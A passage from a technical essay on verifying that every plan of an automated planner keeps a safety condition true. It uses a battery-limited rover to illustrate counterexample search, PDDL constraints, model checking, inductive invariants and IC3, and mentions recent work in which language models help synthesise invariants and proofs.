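The rover achieves both goals in the last state, where it also breaks the condition. But without the fourth and fifth moves, the plan becomes the direct trip, which ends with two units left. The eight-move plan is therefore redundant, and Shrinah and Eder would not accept it as a counterexample.

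If the battery holds at least 6 units, excluding redundant plans leaves only the direct trip. The rover has infinitely many plans, since it can recharge any number of times before leaving. But to visit cell 3 and come home, it must at some point make three moves outwards through the cells in order, and later three moves back, so every plan contains the six moves of the direct trip. Since the direct trip is itself a plan, every longer one is redundant. "Every plan keeps C true" then means only that the direct trip keeps C true, which is false for B = 6 and true for B = 7 and B = 8.

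The search that Shrinah and Eder propose does not fully match their definition. It stops at the first state in which the goal holds, so it excludes wasted actions after the goal is reached but not before. With B = 8, it would return an eight-move plan like the one above, which their definition excludes. This mismatch may be an advantage for an engineer, because real planners produce such plans.

### Planners that waste actions

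Shrinah and Eder acknowledge that a sound planner can return redundant plans, so they limit their results to planners guaranteed not to. Many widely used planners give no such guarantee. In *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025) examined 700 plans that five planners had produced for competition problems where the aim was to find a plan as fast as possible. On average, about 4% of the actions were redundant in plans from LAMA and BFWS, the two least wasteful planners, compared with 12% for Madagascar and almost 23% for YAHSP3. In some kinds of problem, more than half of a planner's actions were redundant. Planners that search for the shortest possible plan avoid this waste, but they cannot solve many of the larger problems.

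One could remove unnecessary actions from a plan before the agent acts, but they are not always easy to find. Salerno and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to put block B on block A. It first picks up block C and stacks it on block D, then picks up B and stacks it on A. No single action can be left out. Removing only the pickup of C would leave the arm with no block to stack on D, and removing only the stacking of C would leave its hand full when it reaches for B. The plan still works if both are removed. The rover's detour between cells 2 and 3 can likewise be removed only as a whole. Deciding whether a plan contains any such group of actions is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

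Removing redundant actions can also make a plan less safe, because redundancy depends only on the goals. Suppose the rover starts with 6 units in a battery that holds 8. If it recharges and then makes the direct trip, it comes home with 2 units left. The recharge is redundant because the rover achieves its goals without it, but if the rover skips it, it comes home empty. Automatic plan shortening should therefore also require the shorter plan to satisfy the maintenance condition.

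### Plans that the agent does not finish

Agents also abandon plans midway. The goal-management system of De Giacomo and colleagues has a separate operation for dropping a goal, because they expect an agent's goals to change as it runs. If every plan keeps C true, C is still true when an agent abandons one of them, because the agent has passed only through states of that plan. What the agent does next could make C false.

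Suppose a rover with B = 8 leaves for cell 3, but its operators call it back at cell 1, and it returns to the depot with 6 units. When they send it out again, a planner gives it the direct trip, which is the shortest plan from the depot, and the rover comes home with an empty battery. None of its plans contained a wasted move, and a check of all non-redundant plans from the original starting state would have found nothing wrong. But the whole journey matches the wheel test followed by the trip, a redundant plan that such a check leaves out. To avoid this, the operators would have to repeat the check from the rover's current state whenever its goals change, much as De Giacomo and colleagues repeat theirs whenever the agent receives a new goal.

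An agent with a plan library can reach an unsafe state even if its goals stay the same, because it starts to act before it has a complete plan. With B = 7, every plan for G is safe, but the rover's goal-plan tree also allows it to test its wheels and then leave without recharging. It sets out for cell 3 with 5 units and gets stranded in cell 1 on the way back. Because this journey doesn't achieve G, it isn't a plan, and a check restricted to plans misses it. For such an agent, the check should cover every sequence the program can produce, whether or not it achieves the goals. This set is smaller than the set of all sequences the model allows, because the tree never has the rover drive back and forth until its battery runs out.

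The reply to these objections is that an unrestricted check also has drawbacks. Engineers who see a counterexample usually change the model to remove it. Shrinah and Eder argue that if no planner would ever have produced that behaviour, the change achieves nothing and may block valid behaviour or introduce a real flaw. For example, an engineer alarmed by the shuttling rover might forbid it to leave the depot without a full battery. With B = 9, this would rule out a wheel test followed directly by the trip, even though the rover would return with one unit left.

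How much this matters depends on the repair. If the engineer instead requires at least 2 units for every move, the battery can never run flat, and the requirement removes only plans that would have broken the condition. With B = 7, it removes none. The rover can still strand itself, but now with one unit of charge that it is not allowed to use.

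## Searching for a plan that breaks the condition

With a battery of at least 6 units the rover has infinitely many plans, so nobody can check them one by one. But every plan for G keeps C true exactly when this statement holds:

**¬∃p [ achieves(p, G) ∧ ∃s ∈ states(p): ¬C(s) ]**

An engineer can check whether every plan for a set of goals G keeps a condition C true by searching for a plan that achieves G but breaks C on the way. This is itself a planning problem, so existing planners and model checkers can do the search. If they find such a plan, the engineer has a counterexample to inspect. If the search covers every possibility without finding one, every plan keeps C true.

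### Recording a violation in the state

A planner looks for a state in which its goals hold, whereas "C failed at some point" is a statement about the past. The rover may break C at the depot and then recharge, after which nothing in its position, charge or visit record shows the violation. The model therefore needs one more bit of memory. The full construction has five steps:

1. Add a flag to the state. It is unset at the start, unless C is already false there.
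2. Give every action a further effect: if C is false after the action, the flag becomes set. No action unsets it.
3. Add "the flag is set" to the goal set.
4. Add a precondition to every action: the original goals do not all hold yet.
5. Search for a plan in the changed model.

For the rover, the actions become:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move to an adjacent cell | Battery at least 1; rover has not yet completed its goals | As before; if the battery falls to 0, the flag becomes set |
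| Recharge | Rover at the depot; rover has not yet completed its goals | Battery rises to B |

The fourth step keeps the search from adding moves after a plan has ended. Suppose a rover with B = 8 makes the direct trip and returns to the depot with two units left. If it then drives to cell 1 and back, it is at the depot with an empty battery, the visit recorded and the flag set. Without the extra precondition, the search could return this journey as a counterexample, although the plan ended two moves earlier.

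The flag at most doubles the number of states. With B = 7 there are 64 combinations of position, charge and visit record, so there are at most 128 states with the flag. With B = 8 there are 72 combinations and at most 144 states. The rover can reach far fewer. For B = 7, a breadth-first search, which examines states in order of how many actions they are from the start, finds 19 reachable states. The flag is set in three of them, where the rover is in cell 1 before the visit, in cell 3, or in cell 1 on the way back. The battery is flat in all three, so no action is possible. The only reachable state in which both original goals hold has one unit of charge and no flag, so the search finds no counterexample.

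The search therefore covers infinitely many plans by examining only 19 states. It examines no state more than once, because when two sequences of actions lead to the same state, including the same flag value, the same actions can follow either sequence.

With B = 8 there are 42 reachable states, compared with 23 if the model has no flag. The search doesn't have to visit all of them, because it finds a counterexample eight actions long. No shorter one exists, since the rover needs eight moves to empty its battery. There are four counterexamples of this length, and each is the direct trip with one extra move back and forth. One of them is the wheel test without a recharge.

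### Using a model checker or a planner

Model checkers accept requirements about whole sequences of states, so the engineer doesn't have to add the flag by hand. In temporal logic, ◇C ("eventually C") means that C is true in at least one state of the sequence. Shrinah and Eder give the model checker a requirement that, in the rover's notation, reads:

**¬(◇¬C ∧ ◇G)**

It forbids any sequence in which C fails at some point and the goals hold at some point. An equivalent form, ◇G → □C, requires C to hold throughout any sequence that reaches the goals. Neither form specifies whether C fails before or after the goals are reached, so both also forbid violations after the plan has ended. Shrinah and Eder therefore also add "G does not hold" as a condition on every transition, which is the fourth step of the construction above. Each sequence now ends at the first state in which G holds, so any failure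 of C must occur in that state or earlier.

The same tool can find plans and check them. In *GRAVITAS*, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) used a model checker called PAT as the planner for a simulated underwater survey vehicle. PAT checks whether a model can reach a state with given properties and, if so, returns a sequence of actions that leads there, which the vehicle follows as its plan. With breadth-first search, this is the shortest such sequence. They note that PAT can also verify that the planning model yields no plans leading to undesired events. For the rover, the two uses would differ only in the goal. Searching for "cell 3 visited, rover at the depot" would return a plan, and adding the flag to that goal would return a counterexample.

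An engineer can also stay with the planner. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009), in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, worked on the "flight rules" of space missions, such as the rule that a rover must have its instruments stored while it moves. At NASA's Ames Research Center they saw engineers checking planning models against such rules by hand. They proposed to turn each check into a planning problem. PDDL, the standard language for planning competitions, has allowed constraints on the whole course of a plan since version 3.0. Its operator "always" corresponds to □ and "sometime" to ◇. For the rover, the engineer leaves the goals as they are and adds one constraint:

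```
(:goal (and (visited cell3) (at depot)))
(:constraints (sometime (< (battery) 1)))
```

The planner has to find a plan that reaches both goals and has a flat battery at some point. If a planner doesn't support such constraints, they have to be translated into the planning model. Shrinah and Eder use a method that turns the constraint into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it follows the plan, and adds the automaton to the model. For "sometime", the automaton needs two states, "has not happened yet" and "has happened", so it is equivalent to the flag. The method leaves the preconditions of the original actions unchanged, so an engineer who wants the search to stop at the goal has to add that condition separately.

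To use the model checker Spin, Shrinah and Eder translated their cave-diving model from PDDL into Spin's language. They did not verify the translation, and say that their results hold only if it is correct. A planner avoids this problem because it works on the original model. Raimondi and colleagues add that planning models often include durations and costs, which are hard to express for a model checker. They also say that a planner may be able to explore part of a state space that is too large to analyze exhaustively. A partial search can find a counterexample, but it cannot show that none exists.

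### When the counterexample is redundant

Shrinah and Eder claim to prove that their search returns only valid counterexamples, which by their definition are never redundant. But with B = 8, all four eight-move counterexamples are redundant.

One step of Shrinah and Eder's proof is wrong. Because the model allows no transitions after the goal, they correctly infer that C fails before the search goes past a goal state. They then conclude that the sequence is a valid counterexample by their definition, but they don't rule out unnecessary actions before the goal. The version for planners has the same gap. They show that the plan achieves the goal and breaks the condition, then treat it as valid without showing that every action is necessary.

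The other half of the proof correctly concludes that if the search finds nothing, no non-redundant plan breaks C. The search covers every plan that ends at the first goal state it reaches, and this includes all non-redundant plans. The restricted model does leave out some plans of the original model, although Shrinah and Eder state that it contains them all. Their definition allows a plan to pass through one goal state and continue to another, and the restricted model excludes such plans. This does not affect the conclusion, because the first part of such a plan already achieves the goals, which makes the whole plan redundant.

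An empty result is therefore stronger than Shrinah and Eder claim. The guarantee also covers planners that waste actions, as long as they stop at the first goal state, so Shrinah and Eder's reservation about such planners is unnecessary here.

When the search returns a plan, the engineer has to find out whether it breaks C only because of unnecessary actions. One way is to remove those actions and check the shorter plan. If the shorter plan still breaks C, the unnecessary actions were not the cause. If it is safe, as the direct trip is for B = 8, some other non-redundant plan might still break C. To find out, the search would have to reject redundant plans and continue, and testing a plan for redundancy can be slow. It may be more sensible to check first whether the agent's planner could return the redundant plan. If it could, the counterexample matters even if the definition excludes redundant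 plans.

### What the goal constraint costs

Requiring a counterexample to reach the goal reduces the search's work, because it can ignore everything beyond the goal, but also adds work, because after finding a violation it must still find a way from there to the goal. Shrinah and Eder ran two experiments to see which effect is larger. They measured work by the number of states the tool evaluated, because running time depends on the computer.

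The first experiment used an artificial model with four variables, each with values from 0 to 31. Two actions per variable raised or lowered it by 1. The goal was for one "critical" variable to reach 14, and the error was for the same variable to reach a value that they varied from 1 to 31. The second experiment used five variables with values from 0 to 15 and no error, and they varied the goal from 1 to 14. Both models have 1,048,576 combinations of values (32⁴ and 16⁵), a size chosen to fit within 10 GB of memory. They compared the search with and without the goal constraint, using Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL:

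| Case | Spin | MIPS-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Error comes before the goal | The goal constraint costs extra states, fewer as the error gets closer to the goal | Broadly similar |
| Error lies beyond the goal | With the constraint, the search has to exhaust the model up to the goal, and finds nothing | Broadly similar |
| No error | The constraint saves states, most when the goal is near | The constraint costs extra states once the goal is more than three steps away |

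The sizes of the models explain Spin's saving in the last case. If the critical variable starts at 0 and the goal is 1, the search never goes past 1, so there are only 2 × 16⁴ = 131,072 combinations to cover. If the goal is 14, there are 983,040, close to the full number. Without the goal constraint, the search must cover the whole model wherever the goal is. Shrinah and Eder attribute the planner's extra work to the automaton, which adds more to the model than stopping early saves.

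The experiments show that the method runs on models of about a million states, but they are weak evidence of how much computation it needs on real models. The critical variable changes by 1 at a time, so it has to pass through every smaller value to reach 14. Every plan therefore meets an error below 14, and no plan meets one above 14. The experiments include no case like the rover at B = 8, where some plans are safe and others are not. The other variables also don't affect the goal or the error, so an engineer who noticed this could delete them and check a model with 32 states.

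### Handling many states at once

A search that stores states one at a time soon runs out of memory, so several techniques treat many states, or many sequences of actions, as one. For each technique, it matters what we can conclude when the search finds no plan that breaks the condition.

Symbolic search represents a whole set of states by a formula and computes all their successors in one operation. If all the variables in the four-variable model start at 0, the states reachable within ten actions are exactly those whose values add up to at most 10, so one inequality represents 1,001 states. The search keeps computing successors until the set stops growing. If it then contains no state in which the goals are achieved and the flag is set, no counterexample exists. Eifler and colleagues used symbolic search in their algorithms for finding which plan properties entail which others.

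A completed symbolic search is as conclusive as one that visits every state, but it may not finish. Tools usually store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed tables of true and false combinations. A diagram's size depends heavily on the order of its variables, and for some formulas every order produces an enormous diagram.

Bounded search asks only about plans of a fixed length k. The engineer writes a formula with a separate copy of the state for each moment:

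**start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ G(sₖ) ∧ flag(sₖ)**

Here step(s, s′) means that some action leads from s to s′. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, then searches for all the states at once. Any solution it finds describes a counterexample. If there is none for lengths up to k, longer counterexamples may still exist. For example, a rover with B = 40 can come home with an empty battery, but only after at least 40 moves, so a search up to length 39 finds nothing. The same search also finds nothing with B = 41, but in that case no counterexample exists at any length, because a rover that starts with an odd number of units never has an empty battery at the depot.

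The shortest counterexample never visits the same state twice, because the actions between the two visits could be cut out. Setting k to one less than the number of states, counting the flag as part of the state, is therefore always enough to rule out counterexamples. For B = 40, this bound is 655, about sixteen times the length of the shortest counterexample. Bounded search is much more useful for finding errors quickly than for proving that there are none.

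Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only by a swap of interchangeable objects. Two identical rovers with B = 7 have 64 × 64 = 4,096 joint states, but only 2,080 if it doesn't matter which rover is which. The goals and the condition must also be symmetric. If one particular rover must visit cell 3, swapping the two changes whether the goals hold, and merging the states would give wrong results. The technique also doesn't reduce the number of states when all the objects differ.

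Partial-order reduction avoids examining every order of actions that don't affect each other. Suppose two rovers each make the direct trip on separate tracks. Their twelve moves can interleave in 924 ways, all with the same final state. If the condition concerns each battery separately, the search needs to examine only one of these orders. But if the condition is that the rovers are never both away from their depots, perhaps because they share a radio link, it holds only in the two orders where one rover finishes before the other starts. A search that examined only one of those two would miss the 922 orders that break the condition.

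A planner's own reductions can cause this mistake because they only need to preserve at least one plan for the goals, and that plan may be safe. Applying the reductions to the model that already contains the flag avoids the problem. In that model, a move that may set the flag no longer counts as independent of the other rover's moves, and a reduction that preserves at least one plan must preserve a counterexample if one exists.

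Each of these techniques reduces computation only for models with the right structure. With continuous quantities, even a perfect search may never finish. Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, in *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*, consider actions that take time. In their example, a match burns for five time units, and mending each of two fuses takes two units and needs light throughout. Their sample plan starts the second repair half a unit after the first one ends, but the gap could be any length that lets the second repair finish before the match burns out, so there are infinitely many variants. Cimatti and colleagues translate such problems into a temporal logic with rational numbers. No algorithm can decide every formula of this logic, so they use methods that sometimes give no answer, though any answer they do give is correct.

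### When the search finds nothing

A counterexample is easy to confirm by carrying out its actions in the model, but a search that finds none is harder to trust because it produces no plan to inspect.

When a planner finds no plan that breaks the condition, the tool may have failed to find one that exists. Some planners discard possibilities to save time and can miss plans this way. Raimondi and colleagues therefore distinguish the plans that exist in a model from those that a given planner can find, and they regard a missed plan as potentially the most critical case in verification. An engineer whose planner runs out of time or memory knows that the question is still open, but if the planner stops normally and reports no plan, the engineer may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Verification therefore requires a complete planner, meaning one that always finds a plan if there is one.

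The requirement may also be true for an uninteresting reason, as "the instruments are stored whenever the rover moves" is true of a rover that never moves. To detect this, Raimondi and colleagues wrote a tool that splits a requirement into parts and generates further planning goals, each met only by a plan in which one particular part determines whether the requirement is true. For the rover's battery condition, the corresponding precaution is the separate check that at least one plan exists.

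Even a complete planner can contain programming errors. One protection is a certificate of unsolvability, in which the planner outputs evidence that no plan exists and a separate program checks it. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) traces these certificates to earlier work by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert. In a model with the flag, such a certificate would show that no plan for the original goals breaks the condition. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses certification for problems in which actions take time.

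### One start and one goal set at a time

A search starts from a particular state and has particular goals, so its result applies only to that state and those goals. Shrinah and Eder expect repeating the check for every possible goal to be practical where the goals use only a few kinds of statement.

An engineer can combine several cases in one search by adding a first action that chooses the starting charge or the goals, though this adds states to the search. This works for any finite list of cases, but not for tracks of every length with any number of cells to visit. PDDL separates the description of the actions, called the domain, from the objects, starting state and goals of each problem. The same domain can therefore be used in infinitely many problems, and a search can cover only finitely many of them.

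The domain also doesn't specify which problems are sensible. The standard model for stacking blocks, for example, allows a starting state in which a block stands on itself. Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2024), in *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains*, propose adding rules that define the legal starting states and giving all problems in the domain one goal, such as "every package has been delivered". If the problems need different goals, the starting state can record them. For example, it can list a destination for each package, and the common goal is then that every package is at its listed destination.

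For the rover, such a domain could cover tracks of any length. The rules would require the rover to start at the depot with a full battery large enough for the track, and the common goal would be to visit every marked cell and return. "Does every plan keep C true?" would then be one precise question about all legal problems. Grundke and colleagues expect that formal domains might allow some forms of model checking for a whole domain, for instance to find out whether it contains unsolvable problems, and proofs of invariants that hold throughout it. They provide the description that such methods need but do not develop the methods themselves.

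Any guarantee of this kind would depend on the rules being right. In *Verifinsta*, Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026) tested 1,688 competition problems against formal versions of their domains. In the final run, 1,560 were found legal, 13 were found illegal, and 115 remained undecided within five minutes and 4 GiB of memory. One of the illegal problems marked a floor tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. The tests also exposed mistakes in the rules. The original rules excluded 127 of 188 problems about making sandwiches for children, mostly because they required as many portions of bread as sandwiches, while the program that generated the problems had supplied one portion per child. If someone had verified a maintenance condition for the domain under those rules, the guarantee would not have covered the excluded problems.

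Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, can already handle some questions about infinitely many problems. *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics* describes a framework for proving invariants, conditions that hold in every reachable state, for every problem in a domain. The framework proves many properties automatically but leaves the core of the proof to the user.

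Stein and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, write both programs and proofs. Each program takes any legal start and goal from one domain and returns a plan. The proof shows that the plan's actions can be carried out in order and achieve the goal, and the proof assistant Lean checks it. In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path, picks up spanners that work only once, and tightens nuts at the end. A legal problem must have at least as many spanners as nuts, and the program has him pick up every spanner on the way. The proof covers paths of every length. Stein and colleagues supplied the rules for legal problems and a set of invariants, and obtained proofs for 12 of 13 domains, each in 9 to 54 minutes.

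Their theorem covers only the plan that the program returns for each problem. A stronger version could add that C holds in every state along that plan. That would be enough for an agent that always uses the program, but it would not show that every plan keeps C true.

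## Checking each action instead of each future

A search for a counterexample covers one track, one battery size and one set of goals at a time. A proof by induction can cover every track, battery size and set of goals at once, because it involves checking each of the rover's actions separately instead of following whole journeys. If C is true at the start and no action can make it false, then C is true after one action, therefore after two, and so on through a plan of any length.

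### The proof rule

The rule has two parts:

1. **start(s) → C(s)**
2. **C(s) ∧ step(s, s′) → C(s′)**

As before, step(s, s′) means that some action leads from state s to state s′. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley calls the two parts initiation and consecution. A statement that satisfies both is an inductive invariant.

The second part splits into one check for each kind of action. The rover has three kinds: moving away from the depot, moving towards it, and recharging. With the check of the start, that makes four checks. Each treats the cell and the charge as unknowns, so the number of checks doesn't depend on how many values they can take. A track of 1,000 cells and a battery of 2,001 units give about four million combinations of position, charge and visit record, but the proof still needs only four checks. For each kind of action, a solver has to determine whether the action can make C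 false in any state where C is true, which can take minutes on a complicated model.

The rule does not use the goals, so if C passes, it also holds on journeys where the agent gives up or ends up stranded.

### Why the battery condition fails

"Battery at least 1" is true at the start, and recharging cannot make it false. But a rover with exactly one unit left is allowed to move, which empties the battery. Bradley calls a state like this, in which the statement is true but one action makes it false, a counterexample to induction. It is weaker evidence than a plan that breaks the condition, because the rover might never reach that state. This rover can run out of charge, however, so "battery at least 1" is not an invariant.

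If the engineer changes the model to require at least 2 units for every move, the condition passes all four checks, but the engineer has then verified a different rover. To verify the original rover, the engineer has to prove a different statement that implies no plan for G breaks C.

### The rover with an odd battery

With B = 7, the rover's cell number plus its charge is always odd. The same is true for every odd B:

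| | Cell number | Charge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | B | B, which is odd |
| Move away from the depot | rises by 1 | falls by 1 | unchanged |
| Move towards the depot | falls by 1 | falls by 1 | falls by 2 |
| Recharge | 0 | B | B, which is odd |

As with B = 7, the battery is therefore never flat at the depot. A rover that empties its battery elsewhere is stranded and never achieves G, so every plan for G keeps C true.

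The proof does not depend on the length of the track or the number of cells to visit. It covers every goal set that includes "the rover is at the depot" and every odd battery value.

A program can check the whole argument, including the part about the goals, if the model includes the flag that records a violation. The statement to prove is that the cell number plus the charge is odd and that, if the flag is set, the battery is flat. A move requires at least one unit of charge, so the flag is unset before the move, and the move sets it only if it empties the battery. The rover recharges only at the depot, where the charge is odd and so not zero, which means the flag is unset then too. In any state that achieves G, the rover is at the depot with an odd charge, so the flag is unset.

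The argument also works on a grid. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the rover's cell and uses one unit of charge, so a rover that starts at the depot with an odd charge never has a flat battery on a cell of the depot's colour. The argument fails on some maps, such as one where the depot and two other cells form a triangle. With B = 7, the rover can go round the triangle in three moves and then go to a neighbouring cell and back twice, which brings it back to the depot with an empty battery.

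With an even battery the first check fails, because the sum is even at the start. No other statement would work either if the battery is large enough for the trip, because the rover can waste moves in pairs until it arrives home with an empty battery. When an inductive proof fails, the engineer does not know whether the claim is false or the statement is just too weak.

### Strengthening a statement

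Strengthening a statement means adding conditions until it becomes inductive. In the first of Bradley's two small example programs, x and y both start at 1, and each round replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x, using the old values. The claim that y is always at least 1 is true but not inductive, because from x = −1 and y = 1 the next round gives y = 0. The missing condition is x ≥ 0, which is inductive by itself and ensures that y never falls.

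The second program replaces x by x + y and y by y + x. Here "x ≥ 0" is not inductive by itself because y might be negative, and "y ≥ 1" is not inductive by itself because x might be negative. They are inductive only together. Bradley follows Manna and Pnueli in advising that facts be proved one at a time where possible, but that is not possible for programs like this one.

The rover's parity statement also has two parts that depend on each other: cell number and charge are never both odd, and they are never both even. Neither part is inductive alone. A move from cell 2 with two units left breaks the first part by leading to cell 1 with one unit, and the next move breaks the second by leading to the depot with an empty battery.

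A strengthening can include states that are unreachable. With B = 7, the parity statement allows 32 of the 64 combinations of position, charge and visit record, although the search found only 19 reachable states. The 13 extra states are harmless because none leads to a flat battery at the depot. Including them makes the statement much shorter than a list of the 19 reachable states.

### How tools look for a strengthening

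One method, k-induction, leaves the statement unchanged but uses the previous k states to check the next one. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck introduced it for finite models in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000). The tool first checks that the statement holds in the first k states of every sequence from the start. It then checks that whenever the statement holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1.

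With B = 7, the statement "whenever the rover is at the depot, its battery is at least 1" is true but not inductive. The check also fails for k = 7, because it includes a rover in cell 1 with seven units, which can't occur in practice. That rover could shuttle between cell 1 and the depot with 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units, satisfying the statement each time, and then reach the depot with none. The check succeeds for k = 8 because no action leads to the first of those states. In general, proving this statement requires k = B + 1, so a battery of 2,001 units requires sequences of 2,002 states. The parity statement needs only k = 1 for any odd battery. Bradley likewise notes that the required k is sometimes small and sometimes prohibitively large. de Moura, Rueß and Sorea combine the two approaches by using failed k-induction proofs to generate stronger statements.

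Property-directed reachability, which Bradley introduced under the name IC3, builds a strengthening out of many small facts. It keeps a series of sets of states, called frames. The first frame contains only the starting states, and frame i contains at least every state that the system can reach in i steps or fewer, usually with many others. The method repeats these steps:

1. Look for a state in the latest frame from which one action violates the required statement.
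2. If there is one, work backwards to see whether an earlier frame contains a state that leads to it. If this reaches the start, the violation is real.
3. Otherwise, add a fact to the frames that excludes the state, made as general as possible so that it excludes similar states too.
4. Carry each fact forward to later frames for as long as it remains true there.
5. When two neighbouring frames are the same, stop. No action leads out of such a frame, so the facts that define it form an inductive invariant.

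For the rover with B = 7, the tool might first find the state where the rover is in cell 1 with one unit of charge left. It can exclude this state with the fact "cell number and charge are not both odd". This fact doesn't carry forward on its own, because a rover in cell 2 with two units could move to the excluded state. So the tool adds "not both even". Together, both facts carry forward, and two frames become the same. The tool has found the parity statement without listing the rover's journeys.

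It might also choose less useful facts and need many more rounds. According to *Improving Convergence Rate Of IC3* (2018), the method on average finishes much sooner than computing the reachable states step by step, but it isn't guaranteed to. Bradley reports that the method is often slower than bounded search at finding errors, though in industrial use it has found deep errors that other formal methods missed.

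### Testing effects while building a plan

Weld and Etzioni put a check of single actions inside the planner. Their planner works backwards from the goals, adding actions that achieve them and then further actions that meet the preconditions of those. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint, which forbids new violations of a condition. For an effect E and a condition C, the test returns the circumstances in which E would make C false. If E makes P false and C is "P or Q", the test returns "Q is false", because only then does losing P matter. If the test returns "false", there is no conflict. Otherwise the planner has four possible responses:

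| Response | When it is available | What the planner does | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect is already true in the starting state | Adds the action as it is | Proportional to the size of the starting state |
| Confront | The effect occurs only if some condition S holds | Adds the action, and a subgoal that S be false when the agent takes it | Proportional to the size of S |
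| Evade | The harm depends on a circumstance R, which the test returned | Adds the action, and a subgoal that ensures R is false afterwards | The time to work out what must hold before the action |
| Refuse | Always | Rejects the action and looks for another | Constant |

In Weld and Etzioni's example, a software agent has to free disk space without destroying any file that has no copy on tape. When it considers deleting paper.tex, the test returns "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start, and it cannot confront it, because the deletion is unconditional. It can refuse the action or evade the harm by adding an earlier step that copies the file to tape.

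The planner never simulates what happens after an action. The test takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of basic statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint when the constraint is written in a standard form using "and" and "or". For the deletion, e = 1 and c = 2.

The disavow rule, as Weld and Etzioni state it, can allow a plan that destroys a protected file. Suppose the user wants more disk space and a blank tape at the end. The planner can copy paper.tex to tape, delete it from the disk and then erase the tape. Erasing has the effect "paper.tex is not on tape", which was true at the start, so the planner may disavow it. The file is then lost. The planner should instead check whether the condition was already false for that file at the start. Weld and Etzioni use this test elsewhere, for restore constraints, which require the agent to leave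 things as it found them.

For those constraints, their planner first finds a plan for the goals without regard to tidiness. It then applies the same test to each action in the plan and adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan disturbs. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it skips that goal and moves on to the next. Because the planner chooses the main actions before it adds any clean-up goals, it can leave a mess that another plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni could have made it go back and revise those choices, but it might then have to try every way of achieving the goals.

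### Checking all plans or building safe ones

Weld and Etzioni's method ensures that the planner returns only plans that satisfy the constraints, except where the disavow rule leaves a gap. It does not show that every plan is safe. With B = 8, some of the rover's plans bring it home with an empty battery, so there is no inductive proof that every plan is safe. The planner can still avoid those plans. To suit the planner's test, we can write a move with the effect "the battery becomes flat" if the charge is 1. The planner confronts this effect by requiring a different charge before the move. A plan with a wheel test then needs a recharge before the trip, while the direct trip needs no change.

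This guarantee covers only plans made by a planner that runs the test. If an operator drives the rover by hand, or engineers replace the planner with one that lacks the test, unsafe plans become possible again. The parity proof depends only on the model, so for odd batteries it covers every planner and operator. An engineer who controls how the agent chooses its plans may still prefer the planner's test, because it works even when some plans are unsafe.

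The test can also reject safe plans. A planner often chooses an action, such as "delete some file", before it chooses the object. Weld and Etzioni say the test may then be too cautious, for instance by treating the deletion as a threat to a protected file when the planner could still choose another one. They believe avoiding such mistakes would take exponential time in the worst case. Refusing actions can also make the planner search much deeper, or never stop. With B = 6, the rover has no safe plan, but a planner could keep trying plans with more and more recharges.

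Both approaches require the model to list everything an action changes. Weld and Etzioni's method also needs the other assumptions of the classical model, including that only the agent changes the world. An inductive proof can include outside events, but it must also check that each kind of event keeps the statement true. The parity statement fails this check if a wheel can slip and make one move use two units instead of one. The sum then becomes even, and the rover can later arrive at the depot with an empty battery.

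### Finding the proof by machine

Finding the right statement is usually the hardest part of an inductive proof. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) say that experts often need weeks or months to find one for a distributed protocol, a set of rules by which several computers coordinate. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, propose the facts inside a version of IC3, while conventional tools checked each proposal.

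The combined method solved all 29 test protocols, but the same model solved only 23 when it had to write each complete invariant itself. In one protocol it failed on, several computers vote on whether to commit a transaction. The model made 44 attempts, each with 13 to 26 facts. Many of the facts were correct, but usually at least one in each attempt was too strong. For example, the model often claimed that an abort signal goes out only if some computer has not voted yes, which ignores computers that vote yes and then crash. When the whole invariant failed, the model could not identify which fact was wrong. Inside IC3, it had to exclude only a few particular states at a time, and the combined method found an invariant in 171 seconds with two requests to the model.

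The division of labour seems to matter more here than the strength of the model, since the combined method still solved 27 protocols with a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash. IC3PO, an older tool without a language model, solved 26 and was often faster, though it failed on three of the hardest. Cao and colleagues searched for each invariant on a small version of the protocol, then used a proof system to show that the invariant holds for any number of computers. Language-model agents wrote most of those proofs. The hardest protocol took 75 minutes, and checking once whether a candidate was inductive could take more than 400 seconds.

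Language models can now also write very long proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs built from these libraries ends normally, without a crash or memory error, for every input smaller than 64 MB. The proof checker Rocq checked the results. The project took a few weeks, whereas such work used to take years of expert effort. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each program (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026).

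The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could run a program on all of them. A proof can cover all of them at once. Some earlier software was verified this way, but the proofs took so much skilled labour that they were practical for few projects. Machines now do much of that labour.

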